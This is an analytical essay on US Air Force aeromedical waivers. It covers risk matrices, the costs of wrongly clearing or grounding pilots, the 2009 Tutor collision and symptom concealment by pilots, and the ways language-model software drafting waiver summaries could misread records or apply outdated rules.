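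In one published example, a transport pilot had two collapsed lungs. Without treatment, the estimated risk of another collapse was upwards of 20–50%. Successful surgery lowered it to under 1% a year, and the pilot received an unrestricted waiver. Because surgery had made another collapse unlikely, there was no need to reduce the severity of its consequences by limiting what the pilot flew.

Even in a case this clear, someone has to check what period each figure covers. If 20–50% is the risk over one year, both ends of the range fall in the "occasional" column. If it is the risk over five years, spread evenly, it comes to about 4–13% a year, which starts below that column and ends inside it. The ACS prints five-year and ten-year equivalents on the matrix for this reason. Software that copied "30% recurrence" from a journal article without the period could select the wrong column even though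 the figure was accurate.

Most cases are less clear-cut. Gray and colleagues describe a 49-year-old transport pilot who smoked, was overweight and had narrowings in three coronary arteries, but whose stress tests were normal. In two sets of data, one from US Air Force aviators, people like him had about a 1% risk of a serious heart event each year. Giving up smoking, taking a statin and exercising might cut that by as much as half. They therefore estimated his annual risk at 0.5–1% for a heart attack or sudden death and 1–2% for angina or a less severe attack. Using the Canadian matrix for transport pilots, they concluded that he might safely return to flying if he kept up all three changes.

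Going back to smoking would raise the pilot's risk above 2%, which they considered unacceptable. His clearance therefore depended partly on a prediction about whether he would smoke again, and a flight surgeon who has known him for years may predict that better than anyone who has only read his file.

### How much certainty a matrix can give

In *Clinical Risk Management Approach for Long-Duration Space Missions*, Gray, Sargsyan and Davis (2010) described a matrix for deciding which astronauts could go to the International Space Station. It was the earliest published medical risk matrix for flying that the ACS could find. They recommended it to make decisions more objective, and reported that some crew members had kept certification they would probably have lost before. But they also warned, according to Mayes and colleagues, that a matrix can make a decision look more objective than the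 evidence justifies. They thought it was better for guiding discussion than for making the decision.

In 2019, Gray and a different group wrote that estimates of medical risk often have wide margins of error, which a matrix does not show. The plausible range for one pilot may run from acceptable to unacceptable, but the reviewer has to choose a single cell.

*Aeromedical decision-making for asymptomatic cerebral cavernous malformations in military pilots* describes 22 military pilots without symptoms who had clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain that might bleed or cause a seizure. A team of specialists disqualified 11. It judged the risk of incapacitation in flight to be "approximately 0%" for the other 11 and let them fly without restrictions. Those pilots flew safely for an average of 34 months, and follow-up scans showed no growth or bleeding.

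This is encouraging, but it amounts to only about 31 pilot-years. With no events in that time, the true risk could still be nearly 10% a year at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk was below 1% a year would take about 300 pilot-years without an event. The specialists had other grounds for their judgment, including the position of each malformation, and they may well have been right. Still, their "approximately 0%" would go in the same column as a figure based on thousands of patients.

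Mayes and colleagues accept that a matrix may hide weak evidence, but reply that the Air Force often has to decide on the best evidence available and already has a standard for how much risk a flying system may carry. They think the benefit of holding pilots to that standard far outweighs the drawbacks. Unlike a bare "disqualified", a matrix also shows a commander whether the physicians are worried about a likely event or a disastrous one. When Mayes and colleagues tried the matrix on past cases, its results closely matched the ACS's earlier recommendations.

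The reply is persuasive about where the limit should come from but weaker on the original complaint, because a well-founded limit doesn't make the risk estimate more certain. Engineers can test pumps until enough fail to estimate the failure rate, but the Air Force may have only a few dozen pilots with a given heart condition. The ACS reduces the danger from uncertain estimates by having specialists argue over each score before they agree on one. Software that went straight from the medical record to a cell in the matrix would skip that discussion, which is what Gray, Sargsyan and Davis recommended using a matrix for.

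### What software would have to be told

Once someone has chosen a column and a row, a spreadsheet could look up the level of risk. Choosing the column and row is the difficult part. Software that recommends an outcome would need the following inputs, supplied by people or estimated by the software.

| Input | What someone has to judge | In the captain's case |
|---|---|---|
| Events of concern | What could go wrong, and what matters in flight | A tear in the aorta, and the side effects of any medicine she takes |
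| Likelihood | Which patients in which studies resemble this pilot | Whether figures from older, sicker people apply to a fit pilot with an aorta of 4.3 centimetres |
| Severity | What the event would do in this aircraft and this job | Whether anyone else could land |
| Effect of treatment or restrictions | How far they lower the risk, and whether they will last | How much a low-G aircraft would protect her |
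| Acceptable level | How much risk the service will bear | Whether the Air Force would accept the remaining risk in a fighter pilot |

The acceptable level of risk is a policy decision, and the software should be given that level. Mayes and colleagues designed their matrix so that an organisation can change which scores count as low, medium, serious or high. A program that inferred the acceptable level from old decisions might learn how cautious the Air Force was when it had plenty of pilots and apply that standard when it was short of them.

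Physicians can disagree about how severe the consequences of a medical event would be in a given aircraft. The Air Force has begun to study this disagreement for people who operate aircraft from the ground. *Comparative Analysis of AMRAAM Severity Assessments* (Heacock, 2026) compares the ACS's severity ratings with those of a physician who is also a drone pilot. A panel of pilots and physicians could settle many ratings in advance for each aircraft and give them to the software as a table. That would be more consistent than having a language model reassess, for every draft, how dangerous a seizure would be in a tanker.

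Likelihood is harder to fix in advance, because it depends on the patient. A language model could find studies and extract their event rates faster than a flight surgeon could, but it would also have to choose among them. For the captain, one study might follow people with larger aortas, another might leave out anyone who exercises hard, and a third might count operations along with tears. The choice of study could move her likelihood rating by a column. If the draft gives only the final figure, her flight surgeon cannot tell that the software made a choice. Including the source, the period and the margin of error would let the surgeon see whether the recommendation would change with a different study.

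## Clearing an unfit pilot and grounding a fit one

A clearance is wrong if the pilot should have stayed grounded or flown only under restrictions. A grounding is wrong if the pilot could have flown within the accepted risk. The outcome alone does not show whether either decision was wrong. If the captain flies with a risk that the Air Force accepts and her aorta tears, her physicians may still have been right to clear her. If she was unfit, they were wrong to clear her even if she retires after twenty uneventful years.

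Most mistakes get only part of the decision wrong. A flight surgeon may clear the captain a month too early, before anyone knows how she tolerates a new medicine. The waiver authority may approve her waiver without restricting her to low-G aircraft, or may bar her from ejection seats when the danger comes from hard turns. These are all wrong clearances, even though the paperwork may differ from a correct waiver by a single line.

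Restricting a pilot unnecessarily is a lesser form of wrongly grounding one. In *AsMA 2025 Meeting Abstracts* (2025), from the Aerospace Medical Association's conference, Syburra and colleagues define a widening of 40 to 45 millimetres at the aortic root as a dilation, and only a larger one as an aneurysm. By that definition, the captain's 43 millimetres is a dilation. If she were taken off fighters because it was labelled an aneurysm in a draft, her squadron would lose a fighter pilot. Few people would notice the mistake, because she would still be flying.

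A pilot who is wrongly cleared can become incapacitated in the air, or can see, think or react a little worse on every flight. Returning to flying can also aggravate the illness. Bedi, in *Air Force medical policies for aviators are research-based, data-driven*, reports that the Air Force monitors aviators' recovery from COVID-19 because exertion can seriously worsen undetected heart inflammation. A crash may also kill people who had no say in the clearance.

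### The Tutor collision

On 14 June 2009 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tutor, a small training aircraft, was flying aerobatics over Oxfordshire with a teenage cadet aboard when it hit a glider. The glider pilot parachuted to safety, but the Tutor's pilot and the cadet died. *Aircraft Accident Report 5/2010* (Claiden, 2010) describes the Tutor pilot's medical history in unusual detail.

The Tutor pilot had severe ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease that had fused most of his spine. An RAF medical officer had renewed his clearance five weeks earlier, and his only flying restriction was a ban on aircraft with ejection seats. The same officer had examined him every year since 2005 without consulting his full service medical record. That record included a 1976 decision to excuse him from parachute drills because a fall might break his spine, and a 1997 letter in which a specialist warned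 that he would have trouble looking upwards in some aircraft.

The medical officer did suspect a problem, and in 2005 he asked for a check in the cockpit. The pilot's flight commander reported no concerns about his ability to look out for other aircraft. But in 2008 four instructors on a training course noticed that the pilot could not complete the full lookout scan. Their commander put a mild comment in the pilot's flying record, and the pilot passed with a high average assessment.

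Claiden concluded that the aircraft collided because the pilots did not see each other in time, and that the Tutor pilot's condition and the heavy traffic contributed. The Tutor probably remained controllable afterwards, which suggests that the impact had incapacitated its pilot. A specialist who reviewed the records thought the pilot's neck might well have broken in the collision.

The error in the clearance is harder to identify, but it was most likely a missing restriction. Claiden thought the medical officer would probably still have declared the pilot fit after reading the whole record, because specialists had called the disease "burnt out". But the officer said he had expected local flying, with no aerobatics except perhaps loops, so a ban on other aerobatics would have matched what he believed he was approving.

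A numerical limit on the risk of incapacitation might not have identified this pilot as unfit. Britain's civil regulator generally accepts a risk of about 0.1% a year for public transport with one pilot and 1% with two. After the accident, it put the risk of a spontaneous spinal fracture in this disease below 0.1%, though it considered the risk of a fracture after a blow borderline for single-pilot work. The pilot's poor lookout was present on every flight, so an annual rate of sudden events would not have included it. Grounding everyone with the diagnosis would also have been wrong. Of 42 US Air Force aviators referred for evaluation with the same disease, 33 received waivers.

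### How often a medical condition plays a part

According to the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, the US armed forces had more than 6,000 noncombat aviation mishaps between 2013 and 2018, which killed 198 people and cost over $9.41 billion. There is no known public count of how many involved a medical condition or a wrong clearance.

*U.S. Statement of Demonstrated Ability Aeromedical Waivers* (Mills and Davis, 2019) summarises the two older studies that come closest. In 1972 Rayman described 447 Air Force pilots who held medical waivers and had accidents between 1962 and 1970. The waivered condition may have contributed in 33 cases, or about 7%. He did not compare them with pilots who had no waiver. Weber made such a comparison for naval aviators in 2002, with 234 pilots in the accident group, and found no association between waivers and serious mishaps.

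Weber's result is reassuring about the waivers the Navy actually granted. It reveals little about missed illness, because a pilot with undiagnosed heart disease has no waiver and counts as healthy. It also cannot show what would happen if the Navy cleared pilots it now refuses.

The answer also depends on how strictly researchers judge causation. Mills and Davis studied American civil pilots with waivers for stable conditions such as poor colour vision or a missing limb. Among mainly private pilots, waivers had no significant link with accidents after adjusting for age, flying hours and other differences. Among commercial pilots, those with waivers had 45% higher odds of an accident, but crop dusting accounted for the excess. The researchers then reread 38 accidents involving the conditions that looked most suspicious. Ten of these, about a quarter, involved something the condition could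 affect, such as control of the rudder pedals by a pilot with an artificial leg, but the official investigators had not blamed the condition in any of them.

*The U.S. Experience with Special Issuance Waivers* (Mills and Davis, 2018) found that private pilots with waivers for illnesses that may progress had 8.7% lower odds of an accident than those without. Illness itself is unlikely to improve a pilot's flying, but the regular re-examinations that these waivers require may reduce accidents, as may greater caution in pilots who know they are ill.

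Military crashes often leave too little evidence to show whether the pilot was wrongly cleared. After an F-15C crashed in Virginia in August 2014, the Air Force's Accident Investigation Board concluded that the pilot had become incapacitated but could not determine why. There were no eyewitnesses or flight data recordings, and the wreckage provided little evidence. Healthy pilots can also become incapacitated. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force display team, died in 2018 after a manoeuvre of more than 8.5 G made him lose consciousness. Counting every incapacitation as a medical failure would therefore exaggerate the number of wrong clearances.

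Minor events are a poor guide too. Air Force Times' *Physiological issues in flight are going down but still persist* (2023) reports that less serious physiological mishaps fell from around 130 in 2017 to 17 in 2022, but adds that many such events go unreported. The available evidence suggests that waivered conditions rarely cause military crashes under the present system, but there is too little of it to estimate the rate of wrong clearances, which anyone testing new software would want as a baseline.

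### What a wrong grounding costs

Wrong groundings leave even less evidence, because a grounded pilot has no chance to show that she could have flown safely. *Aeromedical decision-making for asymptomatic cerebral cavernous malformations in military pilots*, for example, reports that specialists disqualified 11 pilots, six for the risk of bleeding in the brain and five for the risk of epilepsy. Perhaps some of them would have flown as safely as the pilots who were cleared.

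Permanent groundings are rare. McCrary and Van Syoc (2002), in *Permanent flying disqualifications of USAF pilots and navigators (1995-1999)*, counted 157 in five years, or about 0.18% of aircrew a year. The count does not separate right decisions from wrong ones, and it leaves out people who were grounded for months and then returned to flying. In 2018, Curry, of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, described the research on military groundings as limited.

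Temporary wrong groundings are probably much more common, since screening tests produce many false alarms in healthy people. In *AsMA 2025 Meeting Abstracts*, Davenport and colleagues report that electrocardiograms, heart ultrasound and exercise tests have a positive predictive value of 16% for coronary artery disease, so about 84 of every 100 aircrew with an abnormal result would not have the disease. Grounding everyone with an abnormal result until a better test is available may be sensible, but squadrons lose those 84 fit people in the meantime.

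A fit pilot who is grounded loses flying time, and perhaps a command or a career. Her colleagues may also choose not to mention their own symptoms, in which case one cautious decision leads to several pilots flying with problems no physician knows about.

### Weighing one error against the other

Suppose p is the probability that the captain is unfit, Lc is the loss from a wrong clearance and Lg is the loss from a wrong grounding. If the waiver authority clears her, the expected loss is p × Lc. If it grounds her, the expected loss is (1 − p) × Lg, because grounding is an error only if she is fit. Clearing her is the better choice when:

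p × Lc < (1 − p) × Lg, or p < Lg / (Lc + Lg)

If a wrong clearance is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong grounding, for example, the threshold for p is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. Here p is the chance that her true condition falls outside what the Air Force accepts, while the 1% in the 1% rule is a yearly chance of incapacitation.

A threshold of 0.1% is very strict. In 2021 the ACS recommended about 2,030 returns to flying. If p had been below 0.1% for each person, the expected number of unfit people among them would have been at most about two. No published evidence shows whether the ACS is that accurate, and software would have to meet the same threshold.

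The ratio should change with the aircraft. Researchers at the FAA found 39 incapacitations and 11 lesser impairments among US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998, and estimated that such an event had a 4% chance of leading to an accident. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that about one in ten medical events among civil pilots ended in a fatal accident, and that all of those accidents involved a pilot flying alone. The ratios below are invented, but the transport figure is set at 4% of the fighter figure to allow for the second pilot.

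| Pilot | Illustrative loss ratio | Clear if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Single-seat fighter | 5,000 to 1 | 0.02% |
| Two-pilot transport | 200 to 1 | 0.5% |
| Drone operator | 50 to 1 | 2% |

The figures in each row could easily change. A transport may carry dozens of people, and if its loss is ten times as bad as a fighter's, the ratio rises to 2,000 to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.05%. A drone operator who faints endangers nobody on board, and a colleague may be able to take over. But an operator with impaired judgment could kill people on the ground if the drone is armed, so using a single ratio for all drone operators would be a mistake.

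People are likely to set these ratios too high if they compare a crash with a grounding, since most wrong clearances do not end in a crash. Suppose an unfit fighter pilot has a 5% annual risk of incapacitation, equally likely at any hour, and flies 300 hours a year. Her chance of incapacitation in flight is about 1 in 580 a year. A commander who considers a crash 10,000 times as bad as a needless year on the ground should divide 10,000 by 580, which gives a ratio of about 17 to 1 and a threshold of 5.5%. This adjustment does not apply to a problem that high G triggers, or to one that is always present, such as the Tutor pilot's stiff neck.

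The formula also assumes only two choices, when a restriction is often better than both. At the earlier ratio of 1,000 to 1, a wrong clearance is a loss of 1,000 and a wrong grounding is a loss of 1. If there is a 1% chance that the captain is unfit for fighters, clearing her fully has an expected loss of 10, and grounding her has an expected loss of 0.99. If moving her to an aircraft with a second pilot is a loss of 0.3 when she is fit for fighters and 40 when she is not, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 40, or about 0.7, the lowest of the three. Software that can answer only "fit" or "unfit" could not recommend this restriction.

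### When grounding is not the safe choice

Many physicians would say that if they must err, they should err towards grounding. A crash is irreversible, while a grounded pilot can usually return once new tests show that she is fit. This argument is a good one for ordinary peacetime training flights, because they can wait.

Caution fails as a general rule because grounding a pilot rarely cancels the flight. Somebody else flies it, and if the squadron is short of people, that may be a tired pilot or one with less practice. The grounding then replaces a medical risk that a physician has assessed with an operational risk that perhaps nobody has. Caution also has no clear limit, since another test can always raise a new doubt.

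The decision is harder in wartime. If the captain is the only pilot available to support soldiers under attack, grounding her may lead to deaths the same day. If this makes a wrong grounding 50 times as bad as in peacetime, the illustrative ratio drops from 1,000:1 to 20:1, and the threshold for grounding her rises from 0.1% to 4.8%. A commander could therefore be right to ground a pilot in peacetime and right to let her fly in wartime, even if the condition of her aorta has not changed.

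But a wrong clearance is also worse in war. If she is incapacitated, the soldiers lose their support anyway, and the Air Force loses an aircraft it may not be able to replace. If that makes a wrong clearance five times as bad, the ratio is 100 to 1 and the threshold is about 1%. If another rested pilot is available, the loss from grounding her is small even in wartime. The case for accepting more risk depends on a specific shortage, so it should end when the shortage does.

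Wartime demand for pilots does not change p, the probability that a pilot is unfit. A commander may say that the mission justifies a 3% chance that the captain is unfit, but the mission gives him no grounds for lowering the estimate to 1%. If physicians lower their estimates to get pilots into the air, nobody will know afterwards how much risk the service accepted. The Air Force's exception to policy, the last resort after medical appeals fail, keeps the estimate of risk separate from the decision to accept it.

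### Who should set the loss ratio

Physicians are best placed to estimate p and to judge how a seizure or a torn aorta would affect a pilot in a given cockpit. They know less about how much a pilot's absence harms a squadron. They also have a reason to be too cautious, because a physician may be investigated if a pilot they cleared crashes, but seldom for grounding a pilot needlessly.

Commanders know how important the mission is and whether anyone else can fly it, but they also have an incentive to clear a pilot who may be unfit. A squadron commander benefits at once from an extra pilot, and any accident will probably happen after he has moved on. He may also be the pilot's friend. In the Tutor case, the medical officer relied on a flight commander's view of the pilot's lookout. Claiden recommended that the RAF review its policy on such checks, noting that the civil regulator would have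 used an independent examiner for comparable flying.

Senior commanders above the squadron level should therefore set the ratio in advance for each type of aircraft and duty, since they answer for both the missions and the losses, and physicians should advise them on the medical consequences. The flight surgeon and the ACS should then estimate p without considering how badly the squadron needs the pilot. The Air Force already has a suitable forum for setting the ratio. According to Bedi, ACS members and representatives of the major commands review the medical standards every quarter, and they have been considering whether pilots with coronary artery disease, who may receive waivers only for less demanding aircraft, could fly more types.

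A written ratio would also show whether a change of policy reflects a different view of the losses. In 2019 the Air Force began to let some pilots fly during pregnancy without a waiver, and it later made clear that any pregnant aviator could apply for one, regardless of trimester or aircraft. In April 2025 it generally returned to the 2019 rules, which barred flying in the first trimester, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A change like this may reflect new medical evidence, a different view of the losses, or both, and waiver decisions from before and after it would not show which.

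## How an automated clearance goes wrong

Commanders can set the loss ratio carefully and still clear an unfit pilot if p, the estimated chance that she is unfit, is wrong. The file may lack a fact, or the software may misread a fact or apply the wrong standard to facts it has read correctly. A better language model might prevent misreadings, but it can't recover facts missing from the file, such as those in a surgeon's letter that the hospital never sent.

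### Gaps in the record

American service members can get care from military hospitals and clinics or from civilian providers, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. A civilian provider's notes reach the military record only if someone sends them. There is no known public figure for how often pilots' notes fail to arrive. In the veterans' health system, which has a similar problem, GAO's *Veterans' Community Care* found that 33% of referrals to outside behavioural health providers lacked records of the first visit. Flight medicine staff may do better because they must review outside care before they clear a pilot, but they can only ask for notes from visits they know about.

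Notes in the military's own records system, MHS GENESIS, can also be wrong or incomplete. In late 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general sent a survey on electronic records to 7,378 clinicians at eight military hospitals and clinics, but only 701 replied. According to Marine Corps Times' *Errors in DoD's new electronic health care records system raise concerns* (2022), nearly 58% of those who replied had concerns about whether the records were accurate and complete, and 260 had found inaccurate or incomplete information about military patients in MHS GENESIS. The survey is good evidence that such errors occur, but not of how common they are now, because clinicians who had run into trouble were probably the most likely to reply and the Pentagon has since had years to improve the system.

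Some facts are missing because a test never took place. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) describes an "unknown queue" in MHS GENESIS, where the system sends orders when it detects an input error, such as a missing clinic location. If the order for the captain's follow-up heart scan got stuck there, her record would contain no new measurement of her aorta. Software might then write "no documented growth", which would be true but would mislead a reader who assumed the scan had been done.

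Most of these gaps call for better data, so staff have to chase outside records and clear stuck orders. A better model could help where a gap leaves a trace, such as a cardiology referral with no report. Software that only listed these gaps at the top of a draft would still be useful.

### What pilots keep to themselves

A symptom that the pilot never mentions usually leaves no trace. Articles on this problem often repeat that 78.6% of pilots have worried about seeking medical care and that 60.2% have delayed it or gone without because of concerns about their flying status. Both figures come from a survey that Hoffman, Chervu and colleagues (2019) published as a letter, *Pilots' Healthcare Seeking Anxiety When Experiencing Chest Pain*. While the survey was running, *Survey researches when aviators seek medical help*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), described the survey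 as asking pilots at what stage they would get help for chest pain.

Hoffman, Bjerke and Tvaryanas (2022), in *Breaking the Pilot Healthcare Barrier*, describe the survey's 613 respondents as a mix of military, commercial and private pilots, so neither figure applies to military pilots alone. But one of the *AsMA 2025 Meeting Abstracts*, on peer support for military aviators, attributes both figures to "a 2019 study" of pilots without mentioning the mix.

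A later survey gives separate results for the military. Hoffman, Aden and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, analysed answers from 264 military pilots:

- 72% had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their flying status;
- 55.5% had sought informal medical care;
- 42.5% had withheld information at an aeromedical screening;
- 33.7% had flown with a new symptom that they felt needed a medical evaluation;
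- 11.4% had taken a prescription medicine without disclosing it.

These pilots chose to answer an open internet survey, so they may not be typical. The questions also covered their whole careers, and a pilot who once hid a sore knee counts the same as one who is hiding blackouts now. The 42.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how many waiver files lack something important. Even if the true share of military pilots who had ever withheld something were only a quarter as large, it would still be about one in ten.

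Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of 173 active-duty Air Force pilots in which only 38% felt comfortable telling their flight surgeon about a potentially disqualifying problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about 15% of civilian pilots had flown with a new symptom they thought a doctor should evaluate, roughly half the military rate. The researchers suggested that the difference might be due to the military system, or to more military pilots being young and early in their careers. Hoffman, an Air Force doctor, told the magazine for *'Lie to Fly' Is Part of Pilot Culture* that he sees patients who delay care or don't disclose everything.

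Drone operators' records may be especially incomplete. Another of the *AsMA 2025 Meeting Abstracts* describes a survey of 294 current and former Army aviators recruited through social media and personal contacts. Among the 60 drone operators, 61.7% met the screening criteria for anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, and these were volunteers too, but a program that used only the operators' medical records would probably find signs of these conditions in far fewer of them.

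Pilots might be more willing to report symptoms if software shortened the wait for a waiver. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that pilots avoid care partly because they fear the loss of control while they wait for a decision and doubt that they will get their medical certificate back. But a pilot who knows that software will search every note for disqualifying conditions may become more guarded with every military clinician, including the one who treats her back pain. No known study has examined which effect would be larger.

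Protecting pilots' careers would probably do more to prevent wrong clearances than any change to the software. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their medical certificate. But 54% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their careers. No air force can guarantee that for every illness, since some pilots are unfit to fly. But an air force could promise not to punish pilots for reporting symptoms, and tell them how often people with the same condition return to flying.

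### What an examination adds

A blood test or heart tracing can reveal a problem that a patient does not want to talk about. *Flying Under the Radar* (Pitts and Faulconer, 2023) describes an FAA study of toxicology results from pilots in fatal accidents between 1993 and 2003. Nearly 10% had used psychotropic, heart or neurological medicines, and only 8% had accurately disclosed them. Software checking the pilots' medical applications could not have found the medicines they left out.

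The flight surgeon also learns from the conversation. If the captain says that her dizzy spell four years ago was "just dehydration", the surgeon can ask whether she was standing up or pulling G at the time, and whether it has happened since. The surgeon can also notice that a pilot turns his whole body to look behind him, which may mean he has a stiff neck. Software that only summarises a record can do neither. A chatbot could interview pilots, and some might be more candid with it than with a doctor, but others would assume that it reported straight to the waiver authority.

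An examination can fail too. Software that summarised the Tutor pilot's whole service record might have shown the specialist's old warning to the medical officer who examined him every year. The examination and the record each contain facts the other lacks, so an air force that replaced the examination with software would lose much of the benefit of having both.

Commanders may be tempted to cut examinations because flight surgeons are in short supply. At an AMSUS conference, a team from Fort Rucker described an Army trial of annual flight physicals by video. The first phase accepted only low-risk aviators who needed no in-person waivers. The team plans to add technicians who examine the aviator on site while a flight surgeon works remotely. Video physicals keep a physician in contact with each aviator, but the physician cannot feel for a swollen joint.

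### Misread facts

The next failures involve facts that are in the record but come out wrong in the draft.

| Error | What the record contains | What the draft contains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | An aortic valve with two flaps, mentioned in one old scan report | Only the width of the aorta | A heart problem that often leads to refusal goes unconsidered |
| Invention | No scan of the whole aorta | "CT of the whole aorta: normal" | An incomplete request looks complete |
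| Negation | "No family history of aortic tears" | "Family history of aortic tears" | A fit pilot loses her place in fighters |
| Wrong date | An aneurysm repair on 4 July, which a European hospital wrote as 04/07 | A repair on 7 April | The six-month wait ends three months early |
| Wrong status | Surgery planned | Surgery done | A pilot flies without the treatment that was to make it safe |

The last error would reverse the collapsed-lung decision, which depended on the transport pilot's surgery succeeding. Suppose instead that a surgeon's letter had read "surgery planned for 12 March", the hospital had postponed the operation, and a program drafting the summary in April had written "surgery, 12 March". The ACS's matrix would then place the risk at least one column too low, and the pilot could receive an unrestricted waiver with an untreated lung. His flight surgeon should not have sent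 the request until the pilot was stable after treatment. The opposite mistake, reading "done" as "planned", would keep a fit pilot grounded.

In both cases, the rest of the draft could be correct. A better model would make this mistake less often, especially if it detected that the record contained no operation report or follow-up visit. Requiring the software to link to the operation report before describing an operation as done would help even more.

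Research on clinical summaries gives a rough idea of how reliably models handle such text. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which one language model checks what another has written. In one, Chung and colleagues built a checking system called VeriFact and tested it on the records of 100 hospital patients. For each patient, they took a clinician's account of the hospital stay and generated another with a language model. They split the accounts into 13,290 statements, and clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging whether the patient's record supported each statement.

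VeriFact's best version agreed with the clinicians on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single-fact claims. If a draft of the captain's summary made 60 single-fact claims and VeriFact did equally well on them, VeriFact would disagree with the clinicians on about seven. Some of those disagreements could be the clinicians' mistakes, since their agreement with one another ranged from 66.6% to 88.5%, depending on who had written the text and how the researchers had split it.

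VeriFact also often marked the clinicians' own statements as unsupported. Genovese and colleagues explain that the clinicians had mentioned details that were not in the record. A flight surgeon does the same when she writes that the captain runs 10 kilometres without chest pain, which the captain told her that morning. A checker that uses only the record might remove one of the most useful sentences in the summary.

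Two other studies in the review suggest that a summary can seem good and still lack something important. In one, Croxford and colleagues had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, grade summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. Its grades were close to the experts' (a correlation of about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for the experts. But a summary could get a high overall grade and still omit a single fainting spell that matters for a pilot's clearance.

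In the other study, Diekmann and colleagues asked five openly available models to judge 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models agreed with the experts about 95% of the time on inappropriate or incorrect content, but only 68% of the time on missing content, where one model's agreement was 13%. The high scores overstate the models' skill, because serious faults were rare and a model could score well by seldom reporting any. The models are also older than the best ones of 2026. Still, the lower agreement on missing content makes sense, because omissions are harder to spot than false statements.

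All three studies measured how well models check or grade text, so their figures don't show how often models omit or invent information. There is no known published rate of either error for aeromedical summaries.

The way a program assembles its draft can also cause errors. Genovese and colleagues describe a comparison by Brake and Schaaf of two programs that wrote clinical notes, one writing several sections together and the other writing each section separately. In 40 notes, the program that wrote sections together made substantially fewer contradictions about the patient's age, sex and body parts, although standard automatic scores rated the two programs nearly the same. A waiver draft written in separate pieces could similarly put a collapsed lung on the left in the history and on the right in the findings. A physician would probably notice the contradiction but would have to open the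 scan to find out which side was correct.

### Applying the wrong standard

Software can read every fact correctly and still apply an old rule. The September 2022 waiver guide describes the standards "at the time of writing" and refers readers to the December 2020 manual. The 2025 memorandum changed the rules on appeals, but the manual's title page still has the 2020 date and the words "compliance with this publication is mandatory". A program that had only the manual would give a pilot outdated advice on how to appeal.

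The U.S. Air Force's companion manual on flight medicine clinics, *AFMAN 48-149*, has a similar problem. An interim change replaces its paragraphs on medicines that help aircrew cope with fatigue, and the next rewrite will give the manual a new designation. Software that searched the rules could find the old paragraph, the new one or both, and if it found both, it might combine them into a rule that never existed.

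Outdated rules can also keep fit pilots on the ground. Software that still applied the old one-year rule on migraine would ground many pilots for six to nine months longer than necessary. A better model would not prevent this, because it could reason correctly from the old rule and still reach the wrong answer. The Air Force would need to make someone responsible for maintaining a single set of current rules, marked with its date, and removing old versions.

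The software may also apply the rules for a job the pilot no longer has. Suppose the captain has moved from fighters to a two-pilot transport, but her record still lists her old squadron. The draft may then recommend restrictions she doesn't need. If she has moved from transports to fighters, it may recommend an unrestricted waiver on the assumption that a second pilot could land the aircraft. Connecting the software to current personnel data would fix most of these errors, and asking the captain what she flies could catch the rest.

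Conditions that interact are harder to assess. The waiver guide has a separate chapter for each condition, so software could follow two chapters correctly and miss a danger that arises only when a patient has both. The captain's cardiologist might prescribe a beta-blocker, a medicine that slows the heart and can reduce the strain on a widened aorta. The slower heart could make her more likely to lose consciousness in a hard turn. The chapter on her aorta and the rules on her medicine might each seem to allow her to fly, even though the combination makes a fighter a bad choice for her.

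Even unrelated conditions can add up. If two conditions each carry a 0.8% annual risk of incapacitation and are independent, the chance of at least one event in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.008)² = 0.0159, or about 1.6%

Each condition alone would pass the 1% rule, but a pilot with both would fail it. The ACS's matrix uses the highest single score, so it doesn't add the risks either. Its specialists can raise the problem when they discuss the patient, but software that only filled in the matrix would miss it. A better model could look for interactions if told to consider all of the pilot's conditions and medicines together. There may be no studies of rare combinations, so a pilot with one would still need a specialist.

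### A test of aerospace medicine

In 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Aerospace Medicine Principles* compared two general chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, with a custom system that looked up relevant reference material before it answered. The test had 857 free-response questions and 20 multiple-choice questions in aerospace medicine. Readers scored the free-response answers from 1 to 5.

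| System | Average scores for free responses | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 4.23–5.00 | 70% |
| Gemini Advanced | 3.30–4.91 | 55% |
| Custom system with reference material | 4.69–5.00 | 85% |

The researchers found gaps in all three systems' factual knowledge and thought the systems' reasoning might not pass a specialist board examination. The custom system did best, which fits the idea that models need the right documents, but it beat ChatGPT-4 by only three of 20 multiple-choice questions. With so few questions, the true rate of correct answers could plausibly be from 62% to 97% for the custom system and from 46% to 88% for ChatGPT-4, so the test does not establish which is better.

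Much stronger models have appeared since and would probably score higher, but a high score would still be weak evidence that a model can judge waivers. The researchers were interested in medical care during spaceflight, where a crew may have to manage without a doctor on Earth. Exam questions also usually supply the relevant facts and have an agreed answer, while a flight surgeon has to find the facts in a long record and may disagree with a colleague about the answer. The newer *A Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models on Aviation Operational Knowledge* (Hughes, 2026) does not fill this gap, because its 300 multiple-choice questions cover aviation operations, not medicine.

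### The same error in many files

A flight surgeon who misreads a letter makes a mistake about one pilot, but software used across the Air Force could make the same mistake about every pilot with a similar letter. If it treats every operation as done once the planned date has passed, it will be wrong about every postponed operation at every base until somebody notices. If 1 file in 200 contains a postponed operation and the software makes no other mistakes, it will still be right about 99.5% of files, so its average accuracy will not reveal the problem.

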